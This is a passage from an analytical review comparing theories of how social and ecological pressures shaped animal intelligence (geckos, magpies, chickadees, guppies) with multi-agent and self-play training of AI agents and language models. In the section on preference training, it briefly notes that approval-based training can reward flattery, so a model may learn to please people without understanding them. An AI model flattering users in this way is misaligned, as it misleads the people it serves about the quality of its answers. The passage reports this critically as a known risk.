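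Rearing experiments control which animals a young animal lives with from birth or hatching. Szabo and Ringler (2025), in *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?*, used tokay geckos, whose young normally stay with both parents until they mature. Seven geckos grew up alone from hatching, and 13 spent six months with their parents and up to two siblings. All then lived alone for a month before testing. In the learning test, a gecko had to strike a card to get the cricket behind it.

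Szabo and Ringler expected geckos raised alone to learn less well than those raised in families. They report that upbringing affected boldness, and also how much the geckos varied in learning and in their hesitation to enter a new space. The difference in variation does not show that either group learned better on average. The families' terraria also had nearly seven times the volume of those for single geckos, so the groups differed in space as well as company. Earlier experiments on lizards had mixed results. Tree skinks learned equally well with or without a companion, while young White's skinks learned better if they grew up with their mother.

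According to Szabo and Ringler, a 2024 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Speechley and colleagues found general support for the social intelligence hypothesis in comparisons between species, comparisons within species and studies of development. This agreement is useful because the designs have different weaknesses. Shared ancestry can bias comparisons between species, for example, while the stress of isolation can bias rearing experiments. Yet a positive average across all three does not show that social life selected for intelligence, because some of the studies measured only development. Szabo and Ringler also cite a meta-analysis by Lambert and Guillette in which changes to an animal's social surroundings had only a weak effect on learning.

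### Offspring and inheritance

For selection to improve an ability, animals that have more of it must leave more offspring, and the offspring must inherit it. A standard formula in genetics, the breeder's equation, combines the two conditions:

R = h² × S

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts R, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S is how far the breeding animals' average exceeds the population's, counting each parent in proportion to its offspring. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If breeding birds score 10 points above average and h² is 0.3, their young will average 3 points above the old mean. If h² is zero, the average will not change, however many young the best learners raise.

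Magpies seem to meet the first condition. Among 22 females, those with better test scores hatched more clutches, fledged more young and raised more young to independence. These links did not depend on group size. Smulders again suggests hunger as an explanation, since a mother that is keener on food may both score better and bring her chicks more of it. Feeding rate correlated with test scores (0.53), but the sample was only 11 females and the result was not significant (p = 0.09).

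The second condition is more doubtful. In *Heritability of cognitive performance in wild Western Australian magpies*, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) regressed young birds' scores in the colour task on their mothers' scores. They doubled the slope to estimate heritability, because a chick gets half its genes from its mother. At 300 days the estimate was −0.05, effectively zero, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.14.

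That interval looks too narrow for a sample of 12 mothers. An ordinary regression on standardised scores would have a standard error of about 0.3 even before the doubling, but the published one is 0.08, so moderate heritability remains possible. The study again found that birds in larger groups learned faster at 300 days, but it used fledglings from the same two years as the work on social contact, so this result is not independent confirmation.

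Jackdaws allow a test of the idea that long-term pair bonds select for intelligence in birds. Hahn, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness*, filmed wild pairs in nest boxes. While some of the males were away, the researchers played the calls of a strange male to the incubating female, for whom such intruders are a danger. Males with stronger bonds changed their behaviour more when they returned, which suggests that they noticed their partner's distress. Strongly bonded pairs also timed hatching better to the year's conditions. But they did not raise more or heavier young, so this study did not find the expected reproductive advantage.

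Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies on 26 species in which researchers tested animals' cognition and then recorded their survival, reproduction or a related measure. The studies reported 211 relationships between test scores and these measures, of which 149, or 71 per cent, were not statistically significant. In 48 cases animals with better scores did better, and in 14 they did worse. Better performers did worse in the southern pied babbler, for example, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*.

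If cognition never mattered and the tests were independent, chance would produce about five significant results in each direction. The 48 positive results far exceed this, but selective publication may explain part of the excess. Larger studies were less likely to report a significant effect, and none of the 45 studies was preregistered. Nearly 70 per cent of the significant results held only in some cases, such as for one sex or age group.

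The 149 other results do not prove that cognition made no difference, because Madden and colleagues counted significant results without checking whether each study was large enough to detect a modest effect. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* points out that most such studies last only two or three years and could miss selection that acts through rare events. Selection may also have already spread the most useful variants through a population, leaving few differences to measure. The review by Madden and colleagues therefore gives little support to constant selection for better cognition, but it does not refute weak or occasional selection.

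Madden's team found effects on survival more often than effects on reproduction. After adjusting for other features of the studies, they estimated the chance of a significant result at 43 per cent for survival and 9 per cent for reproduction. This fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, problem solving, inhibitory control and, in males, reversal learning predicted survival better than a general intelligence score did. Nobody had yet tested whether the mice inherit these abilities.

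### Winter and memory in mountain chickadees

The strongest evidence for selection on a mental ability comes from the mountain chickadee, a small bird that lives in western North America all year. Each autumn and early winter, a chickadee hides tens of thousands of food items in separate places, and it needs to find them again to survive until spring. Winters are harsher at higher elevations, so the ecological intelligence hypothesis predicts that birds there will have better spatial memory. Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues have studied food-storing chickadees for almost 30 years.

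Studies listed in Ashton and colleagues' review found that chickadees from higher elevations have better spatial memory and a larger hippocampus with more neurons. Birds from harsher places also hide more food. According to *What's in a mate?*, this difference persists when birds from different places live under the same conditions, which suggests that it is inherited.

Pravosudov's team tests wild birds with sets of eight feeders that detect an electronic tag on a bird's leg. Only one of the eight opens for each bird. A bird with a good memory soon stops visiting the other seven, so its number of wrong visits measures how well it learns the location. In 2019 Benjamin Sonnenberg and colleagues reported that, at high elevation, young birds that made fewer errors were more likely to survive their first winter. *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies*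 summarizes later findings that spatial ability has a strong genetic basis, is under directional selection and predicts a longer life, particularly at high elevations.

Chickadees therefore meet both conditions of the breeder's equation, and researchers know what the ability is for. The populations at different elevations also interbreed, which would tend to erase inherited differences unless selection was strong. However, good health might explain why some birds both remember well and survive well. High-elevation parents may also invest more in each chick, which could improve its memory without any genetic difference.

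The ability under selection is narrow. The same review lists a study that tested mountain chickadees on spatial memory and reversal learning. High-elevation birds had no advantage on either task and a disadvantage on one. A memory suited to keeping thousands of locations for months may be slow to replace old locations with new ones. If so, harsh winters can improve one kind of memory without producing the flexibility that the cognitive buffer hypothesis requires, or the wider set of abilities found in apes and crows.

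### Guppies bred for larger and smaller brains

Laboratory selection can show directly the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues ran a selection experiment on guppies, small fish that produce a new generation within months. They started with three separate populations of 75 pairs each. Because they could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, they let each pair breed first. They then compared the parents' brain sizes with those expected for their body sizes, and bred the next generation from the young of the pairs with the largest and smallest brains relative to their bodies.

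*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations the large- and small-brained lines differed in relative brain size by 9 per cent in females and 7.7 per cent in males. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in neuron number. This rapid response shows that much of the variation in guppy brain size is inherited.

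In the main experiment, published in 2013, large-brained female fish were better at learning to tell two symbols from four for a food reward. But large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young in their first brood. These reductions support the view that a brain competes with digestion and reproduction for energy, which is an assumption in most of the mathematical models.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the experiment showed better learning in large-brained fish. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). A fish can score well for reasons other than learning. One with a small gut, for example, might be hungrier and so try harder for food. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), by Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, makes hunger a less likely explanation, because it reports that large-brained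 males learned a maze faster than small-brained males when the reward was a female instead of food.

The advantage does not extend to every kind of learning. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice changed repeatedly, and found no effect of brain size on how they learned. The researchers had selected for total brain size, so different parts of the brain may have grown by different amounts, improving only some abilities.

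Because the researchers chose the parents by brain size, the guppy experiment cannot show which natural pressure would favour a larger brain. Predation is one candidate. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived better among predators than small-brained females, but large-brained males had no such advantage. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* suggests a possible reason for the difference. Males from the large-brained lines also had more pronounced sexual ornaments, which may have made them easier for predators to see.

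## Artificial agents trained under social and ecological pressure

In a simulated world, unlike in the guppy experiments, researchers can choose the pressure that learning agents face. They can place the agents with rivals, with skilled companions or in unfamiliar surroundings, and record which abilities appear. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an agent's parameters so that actions followed by a higher numerical reward become more likely.

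### How rivals create a curriculum

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a one-player version of the board game Go. The player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Once a second player adds white stones, each side's good moves become new problems for the other. An autocurriculum is a sequence of problems that learners create for one another, without a teacher to design it.

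A simplified game of hide-and-seek, with invented figures, shows how the sequence develops. Each entry is the chance that the seeker finds the hider.

| | Hider runs | Hider builds a shelter | Hider also locks the ramp away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker chases | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Seeker climbs a ramp | 40% | 70% | 15% |

While the hider runs, chasing works better than climbing, so the seeker has no reason to learn about ramps. The hider then discovers shelters, which cut its risk of being caught from 80 to 10 per cent. The ramp becomes useful only then, because it raises the seeker's chance of catching the hider from 10 to 70 per cent. That gives the hider a reason to lock the ramp away. Neither player has to explore for its own sake, because each does whatever currently works best and the other's progress keeps changing which strategy that is.

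If the hider could not lock the ramp away, its best response to a climbing seeker would be to run again. The seeker would go back to chasing, and the cycle would repeat forever. Leibo and colleagues compare such cycles to rock-paper-scissors. Agents can also fall into a cycle by forgetting how to beat old strategies, so designers often train them against many earlier versions of themselves.

Leibo's team draws directly on the social intelligence hypothesis, citing Humphrey, Byrne and Dunbar. Humphrey's ratchet is an autocurriculum with natural selection as the learning process. But the team expects autocurricula throughout animal evolution, so autocurricula alone cannot explain why humans differ from other apes. They suggest that human culture preserves old solutions long enough to break the cycles. The intelligence of crows and apes is similarly hard to explain by autocurricula alone, because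 almost every animal has rivals, predators or prey that adapt to it, yet few lineages have evolved large brains.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but scored nothing for doing so.

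At first the seekers chased the hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area before building.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, although the researchers had expected no further strategies to emerge. The seekers could do this because the simulation let an agent push itself along while gripping the box beneath it. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

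This took 380 million games of 240 time steps each, or about 91 billion steps. By contrast, most of the tool-using Hawaiian crows reached for food with a stick in their first trial. But the networks started with random parameters, without the long evolutionary history that shaped the crows.

The results depended on the physical setting as well as on competition. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, fewer stages appeared. Changing the locking rules or the minimum number of long boxes could greatly increase the training the agents needed. The experiment therefore shows what competition can produce in a world with suitable objects, and its results may not hold in other settings.

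For comparison, the team trained other agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe, because there were then so many possible situations that novelty gave little guidance. Competition directed the competing agents towards useful objects without the researchers having to specify those objects in the reward.

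To test whether the agents had acquired more general abilities, the researchers gave them five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents trained for novelty and agents that had no prior training.

| Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both |
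| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The shelter result is the most surprising, because the hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker's team suspects that the network had learned each skill in a form tied to the original game, which made it hard to reuse. The counting task resembles tests of object permanence, which many corvids pass. The agents' performance on it did not improve steadily across the six stages, although their memory for places did improve. Competition produced a series of strategies but little of the flexibility that researchers attribute to apes and crows.

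Later work on competitive games has paid more attention to which opponents a program faces. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaStar, which reached champion level in the strategy game StarCraft II after training against several pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn to counter particular strategies. Another program combined similar methods with a language model and played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. But the review cites evidence that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, strong players end up with only a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle, at which point the arms race supplies no new problems.

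### Agents that copy and agents with relatives

The cultural intelligence hypothesis emphasises skilled companions rather than rivals. In most artificial imitation learning, engineers adjust a network's parameters until it reproduces demonstrations. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a preprint by Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind, instead describes an agent trained to copy an expert during a task while its parameters stay fixed. The agent has to visit several places in the right order in a simulated environment called GoalCycle3D. After training, it could follow an expert through layouts it had never seen and remember the route.

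*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent could also learn from a single demonstration by a person, although its training had included no human data. Ordinary reward can therefore produce an agent that learns socially, but good copying supports the cultural hypothesis only if the agent also becomes better at learning alone. Copying can even slow progress. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that when inventing something takes a lot of effort, animals that copy may do better than inventors, which leaves fewer inventions to copy.

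Reproduction is missing from most of these experiments, and with it the family ties that shape much animal cooperation. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose giving each agent a string of artificial genes and rewarding it partly for the success of others that share them:

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) × rⱼ

Here rᵢ is agent i's own reward, and h(i, j) is the fraction of genes it shares with agent j. The sum covers all the other agents. If two agents match in three genes out of four, each receives three quarters of the other's reward on top of its own.

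Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 agents that played the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation cost an agent c and gave its partner a benefit b. The agents learned to cooperate when h × b exceeded c, where h is the fraction of genes the two agents shared. This condition is Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology about when animals should help relatives. With b = 2 and c = 1, for example, agents should cooperate only if they share more than half their genes.

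This result follows almost directly from the reward. Helping changes an agent's total by h × b − c, so any agent that maximises its total will help when this change is positive. The experiment confirms that simple learners can find this solution, but it had no arms race and no agent reproduced. The team plans a richer world with limited food, in which parents give a quarter of their health and resources to each offspring. The team predicts that increasingly complex social strategies will emerge in that world, but has not yet tested this.

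### Worlds that keep changing

An environment that keeps presenting new problems is the ecological counterpart of a clever rival. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues built a system called POET, in which a program altered obstacle courses as simulated walkers learned to cross them. The program kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard. The walkers eventually crossed some courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not. A useful sequence of problems can therefore arise without an opponent.

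DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale in 2021 with XLand, a simulated space in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of each game. Adam Stooke and colleagues trained agents there on hundreds of thousands of different games, again choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. The agents could make some progress on nearly all of a set of unfamiliar games without further training. AdA, a successor published in 2023, improved with its parameters fixed over repeated attempts at a new task, about as fast as human players did.

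The XLand agents transferred their skills more widely than the hide-and-seek agents, which suggests that variety in training matters at least as much as competition. But XLand does not isolate ecological pressure, because many of its games include other players. The cognitive buffer hypothesis also describes a somewhat different pressure, in which new conditions kill inflexible animals, whereas each new XLand world gives the same network more practice.

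### Language models that play against themselves

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether competing in games could improve a language model's reasoning on unrelated problems. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple trading game. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

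A difficulty is that one side often has an advantage. The team therefore kept a running average, b, of the results for each role in each game, and trained the model on the difference between the actual result, R, and that average:

A = R − b

If the first player averages 0.4, a win in that role counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model learns more from an unexpected loss than from an expected win. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on the reasoning tests fell.

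With the correction, average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent for one small model and from 39.5 to 49.6 per cent for a larger one. Neither had previously been trained to follow instructions. Two models that had already received further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, so part of the larger gains may come from getting a model to use reasoning ability it already had. Training on three-card poker alone raised the small model's score to 43.4 per cent, nearly as high as training on all three games.

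An improving opponent did seem to help. Models that trained against a fixed opponent improved at first, then levelled off. One went from winning none of its games against a Google model to winning 62.5 per cent. Self-play led to higher scores on the reasoning tests. Models in self-play also won about half their games against slightly older versions of themselves throughout training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the challenge kept pace with the player. The test scores are better evidence, because the win rate would also stay near half if neither side were improving.

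A larger experiment separates the effect of copying from that of competition. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write 26 new two-player games to add to the three in *SPIRAL*. A larger model played all these games against itself, and the team trained four smaller models to reproduce its reasoning and moves. The smaller models then played against copies of themselves. The table shows their average scores, in per cent, on 13 reasoning tests.

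| Model | Before | After copying | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Copying the larger teacher model accounts for most of the improvement, and self-play adds between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The benefit came mainly from the teacher's written reasoning rather than its moves, and the games were not essential. The first model in the table reached 60.8 by copying the teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, slightly below the 62.5 it reached by copying games. The Mistral model scored 5.8 points higher with the ordinary problems than with the games. When the team kept the games but removed the teacher's reasoning, all four models ended up below their starting scores.

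Variety helped here too. With the amount of training data held constant, the first model scored 59.1 after copying games from 4 families and 63.5 after copying games from 23. Li and colleagues also repeated self-play on the three original games after a copying stage, and gained only 0.2 to 1.9 points, compared with 10 in *SPIRAL*, although the two projects used different tests. Their main comparison lacks a group that received the same amount of reinforcement learning without an opponent, so even these small gains may not depend on competition.

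### How far the comparison with evolution goes

These experiments support one part of Humphrey's argument by showing that rivals that improve together can supply each other with problems of suitable difficulty, and that learners can solve problems nobody designed. Like the mathematical models, they show that the mechanism can work, but they do not show that it enlarged any animal's brain.

Competition in hide-and-seek could not have enlarged the agents' networks, which were fixed at 1.6 million parameters in the standard version of the game. A larger network also would not have left an agent with less food or fewer offspring. In McNally's cooperation games, by contrast, networks could evolve to be larger, but each neuron reduced fitness. Hide-and-seek therefore tests whether competition makes learning possible, while the social brain hypothesis is about whether competition makes a larger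 brain worth the energy it uses.

The agents also had no life history, meaning no growth, breeding age or natural lifespan. In González-Forero's model, large brains evolved because skills learned early increased fertility later, and these agents had no equivalent. Their reward was also fixed, so a hider scored well by staying out of sight, whereas a real animal in hiding gradually starves. An animal has to balance food, safety, companions and breeding, which may be part of why flexible behaviour is useful.

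In the main hide-and-seek experiments, all the agents used the same network, so whatever one agent learned was immediately available to the rest, whereas a heritable improvement in an animal takes generations to spread. Baker's team found that agents with separate networks went through the same six stages but needed more practice, so sharing speeds up the process but is not necessary for it. Gradient descent also speeds it up because it does not depend on chance mutations.

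A few systems come closer to evolution. Leibo and colleagues developed Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which successful groups of agents grow in number and so increase competition for limited resources. In 2020, João Abrantes and colleagues trained agents that learned to survive and reproduce. A test of the social brain hypothesis would need to combine such a population with networks that use more energy as they grow.

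### Whether AI needs social interaction to advance

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to better AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating new data. A system trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result. An agent that acts in the world can produce its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it settles into a routine and stops learning. Other agents keep changing the world, so the team expects competition, social relationships and cultural transmission to help agents keep generating new data, especially in combination.

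The proposal identifies a real problem but, by its own account, has solved little of it. It reports that each mechanism has had only partial success, that arms races stall, and that current multi-agent systems do not build one innovation on another as human cultures do. It also notes that close cooperation can reduce the intelligence of individuals. Social mammals that live among close relatives and divide their labour tend to have smaller brains, as do worker castes in some insects.

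There is also evidence that a system can improve well beyond its starting point without social competition. POET produced new problems without rivals. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, with no opponent. In *GameSmith*, ordinary reasoning problems were nearly as useful as games for most models and more useful for one. These results do not refute the claim about long-term progress, because people wrote the problems or chose the rules.

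The claim is also difficult to test because the team defines social interaction broadly enough to cover cells in a body, parts of a single agent and people exchanging text with language models. The definition could also include the internal dialogue that some reasoning models generate. If all of these count, almost any successful system will have had some social interaction. The claim would be easier to refute if it were only that agents trained among independent rivals or companions will keep discovering things that equally well-trained solitary agents do not. Neither hide-and-seek nor self-play between language models has yet shown such an advantage over the long run.

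## Language models and the argument from missing pressures

Language models learn chiefly from text, and none of them has to outwit a rival for food or survive a winter. It may seem to follow that they should lack the abilities that apes, crows and parrots appear to share. In steps, the argument is:

1. Social life, foraging, tool use, changeable conditions or learning from others produced the shared abilities in animals.
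2. Nothing else would have produced them.
3. AI training lacks these pressures.
4. We should therefore not expect AI systems to have the abilities.

The opening premise is uncertain because biologists disagree about which pressures enlarged brains and whether a crow and an ape that pass the same test have the same ability. Even if the premise is true, it only describes how animals became intelligent. Harsh winters seem to have improved the memory of mountain chickadees, but a good memory might also arise in other ways.

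A simple formula shows how much depends on the claim that nothing else would have worked. Let p be the chance that the pressures give a system some ability, and q the chance that another process does. If the two are independent, the chance that the system has the ability is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, P is 0.8. Removing the pressures sets p to zero, and P falls to 0.5, the value of q. The conclusion therefore follows only if q is small. We cannot estimate q for a neural network from comparisons among animals, because every animal is a product of natural selection.

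### Pressures and the problems they pose

A selection pressure combines a problem with a consequence. A raven at a carcass has to judge what a rival will do, and if it judges badly, it may eat less and raise fewer young. AI training can pose the same problem with a different consequence, such as a larger error or a smaller reward. The argument depends on whether training poses the problem and changes the system to handle it better.

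| Pressure on animals | Problem | Nearest counterpart in AI training | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals and partners | Predicting what others will do | Predicting what people write; earning their approval | Lasting relationships and alliances |
| Hidden or scattered food | Finding it and working out how to reach it | Reinforcement learning in games and software | Hunger and a body |
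| Changing conditions | Giving up habits that stop working | Varied and unfamiliar tasks | A risk of dying |
| Skilled elders | Learning what they know | Imitating human text | A demonstrator that responds to the learner |

Predicting the next word may be the part of a language model's training that most closely matches social life. Suppose that in a story Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves the key to a box, and Anna comes back and looks for it in the "drawer". The usual measure of error for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If the model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.3, the error is 1.20, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training therefore favours any change that helps the model predict where a person with a false belief will look. Novels, quarrels and negotiations contain many such problems.

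The people who wrote the training text also had social lives. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe human cultural evolution as what generated the data, and Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call that data the accumulated output of human social cognition. If these descriptions are right, social pressures acted on the writers, and some of the effects reach the model through their writing.

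A defender of the argument can reply that text contains answers as well as problems. A model might repeat what people wrote about similar situations without working anything out, much as Humphrey suspected that copied techniques could take the place of intelligence in chimpanzees. Low prediction error doesn't show whether a model is copying or reasoning, because both reduce it. Tests on problems that differ from anything in the training text are more informative.

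### Approval and interactive tasks

After the text-prediction stage, developers usually train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's score is one point higher, the formula predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose A. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

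Anticipating approval is a narrow social problem, because the scoring network does not form alliances, remember how the model has treated it or try to outwit the model. Evans and colleagues compare this kind of training to a parent correcting a child. The training can also reward flattery, so a model may learn to please people without understanding them any better.

Reinforcement learning in interactive tasks is closer to foraging. When a model runs a program it has written and the program fails, the model has to find the cause and try something else, as a capuchin does with a nut that will not open. Success depends on whether the program works, not on what a person would say about it. Such tasks can require the model to explore and recover from mistakes, although it does not have to weigh the reward against hunger or danger.

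AI training therefore lacks the pressures of hunger, death and reproduction. It is much less clear that training lacks the problems animals had to solve, and the argument depends on those problems being absent.

### Conversation in reasoning models

Some researchers think social patterns appear in AI reasoning even when nobody rewards them. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and their developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without this training.

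Another language model counted four behaviours in the written reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After allowing for the problem and the length of the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart, the difference was 45.9 points.

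Kim's team also tested whether such behaviour affects accuracy. They took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Its accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and weakening the feature lowered it to 23.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that conversation does, because strengthening the feature also made the model check its results more often. The team's definition of conflicting perspectives also includes remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right", which a person working alone might write.

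In the most relevant experiment, Kim and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They gave 90 per cent of the reward for accuracy and 10 per cent for using the right format. Over 250 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 58 per cent. Its output also came to include more questions with answers and more conflicts between perspectives, although neither was rewarded. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined.

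This shows that dialogue-like reasoning can spread because it goes with correct answers, but not that the model invented it. Suppose a model writes in dialogue form with probability d and is right with probability a_D when it does and a_M when it does not. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the push towards dialogue is proportional to:

d × (1 − d) × (a_D − a_M)

If d is 0.1 and the two accuracies are 0.5 and 0.3, the push is 0.018. If d is zero, the push is also zero, however useful dialogue would be. Reward can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, which is determined by its earlier training. Qwen-2.5-3B had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which would have included conversations, arguments and people correcting themselves. The reward may therefore have selected a habit that people already had.

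In a further experiment, the team first trained models on either invented dialogues or single-voice solutions to the same problems, then rewarded them for accuracy. After 40 steps, Qwen models that started with dialogues reached about 38 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 per cent for the others. With Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. Dialogue therefore seems a useful starting point, but both models had already learned from human text. A cleaner test would start with a model whose training text contained no conversation or argument. Such text would be hard to assemble, because even textbooks contain questions and replies to objections.

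Evans and Agüera y Arcas worked on Kim's study, and their essay with Bratton draws a stronger conclusion from it. They write that models are rediscovering "through optimization pressure alone" that sound reasoning is a social process. This fits poorly with their own description of the training data as the output of human social life, because optimisation did not work alone if the data already carried social habits.

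The essay also claims that primate intelligence "scaled with social group size, not habitat difficulty", citing only Dunbar's 1998 review. The evidence is far more mixed, since diet or home range has often predicted primate brain size better than group size. The essay's practical proposal, to build AI from many interacting agents, does not depend on this history. Researchers can test it by measuring how well such systems work.

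### Tracking what others know

Researchers have mostly tested theory of mind in language models with stories about false beliefs, like the one about Anna's key. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new problems, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman had found that small changes to such problems could make the earlier GPT-3.5 fail. In one standard problem, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to take into account that the person could see the popcorn.

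Ullman's result is what we would expect from a model that had learned how such stories usually end instead of tracking what the person could see. But it comes from an old model, and later ones have improved. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites work by Trott and colleagues on 41 openly available models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know. The statistics of language did not fully explain how people respond to the same stories. Text may therefore teach a model some, but not all, of what people use to track beliefs.

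Games are a harder test because the player has to use a prediction, not just state it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games. In one, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. A program played the employer, taking into account what the player probably expected it to do. This resembles Humphrey's chess match, since a good player has to consider how its own moves will change the opponent's.

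GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round in the employee game, not significantly different from people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, but this rose to 27.8 when it was instructed to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The same instructions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than random guesses. A higher score in this game therefore does not prove that a model understands its opponent. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, which may explain some of Gemini's gain.

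The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the people. The comparison slightly favours GPT-5, because the people had at most three seconds per choice. Still, GPT-5 had to adapt to an opponent's behaviour over 40 rounds, which is hard to explain as recalling an answer from a familiar story.

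Models do worse when they have to cooperate with partners who know different things. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed language models in a simulated house, where each could enter only certain rooms and send a limited number of messages. The team kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so failures should reflect poor communication more than trouble with doors or furniture. On the hard set, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts. On average, the same models correctly answered 45 per cent of questions about what their partners knew.

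Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what others know but cannot reliably act on it. The score of zero on the hard set overstates this weakness, however, because the team generated that set largely from examples that current models had failed. On the standard set, models sometimes acted on what others knew better than they reported it. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2 per cent of tasks in single attempts but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions. Reporting what others know and acting on it may therefore be partly separate skills.

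### Physical problems and unfamiliar games

Animal-AI, a simulated arena, allows a more direct comparison with animals because its tasks copy laboratory experiments on them, including tests with detours, hidden objects and simple tool use. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues let several language models control an agent there without special training. The models completed some tasks but did worse than children. This is evidence against the abilities of the 2024 models, which are much weaker than those of 2026.

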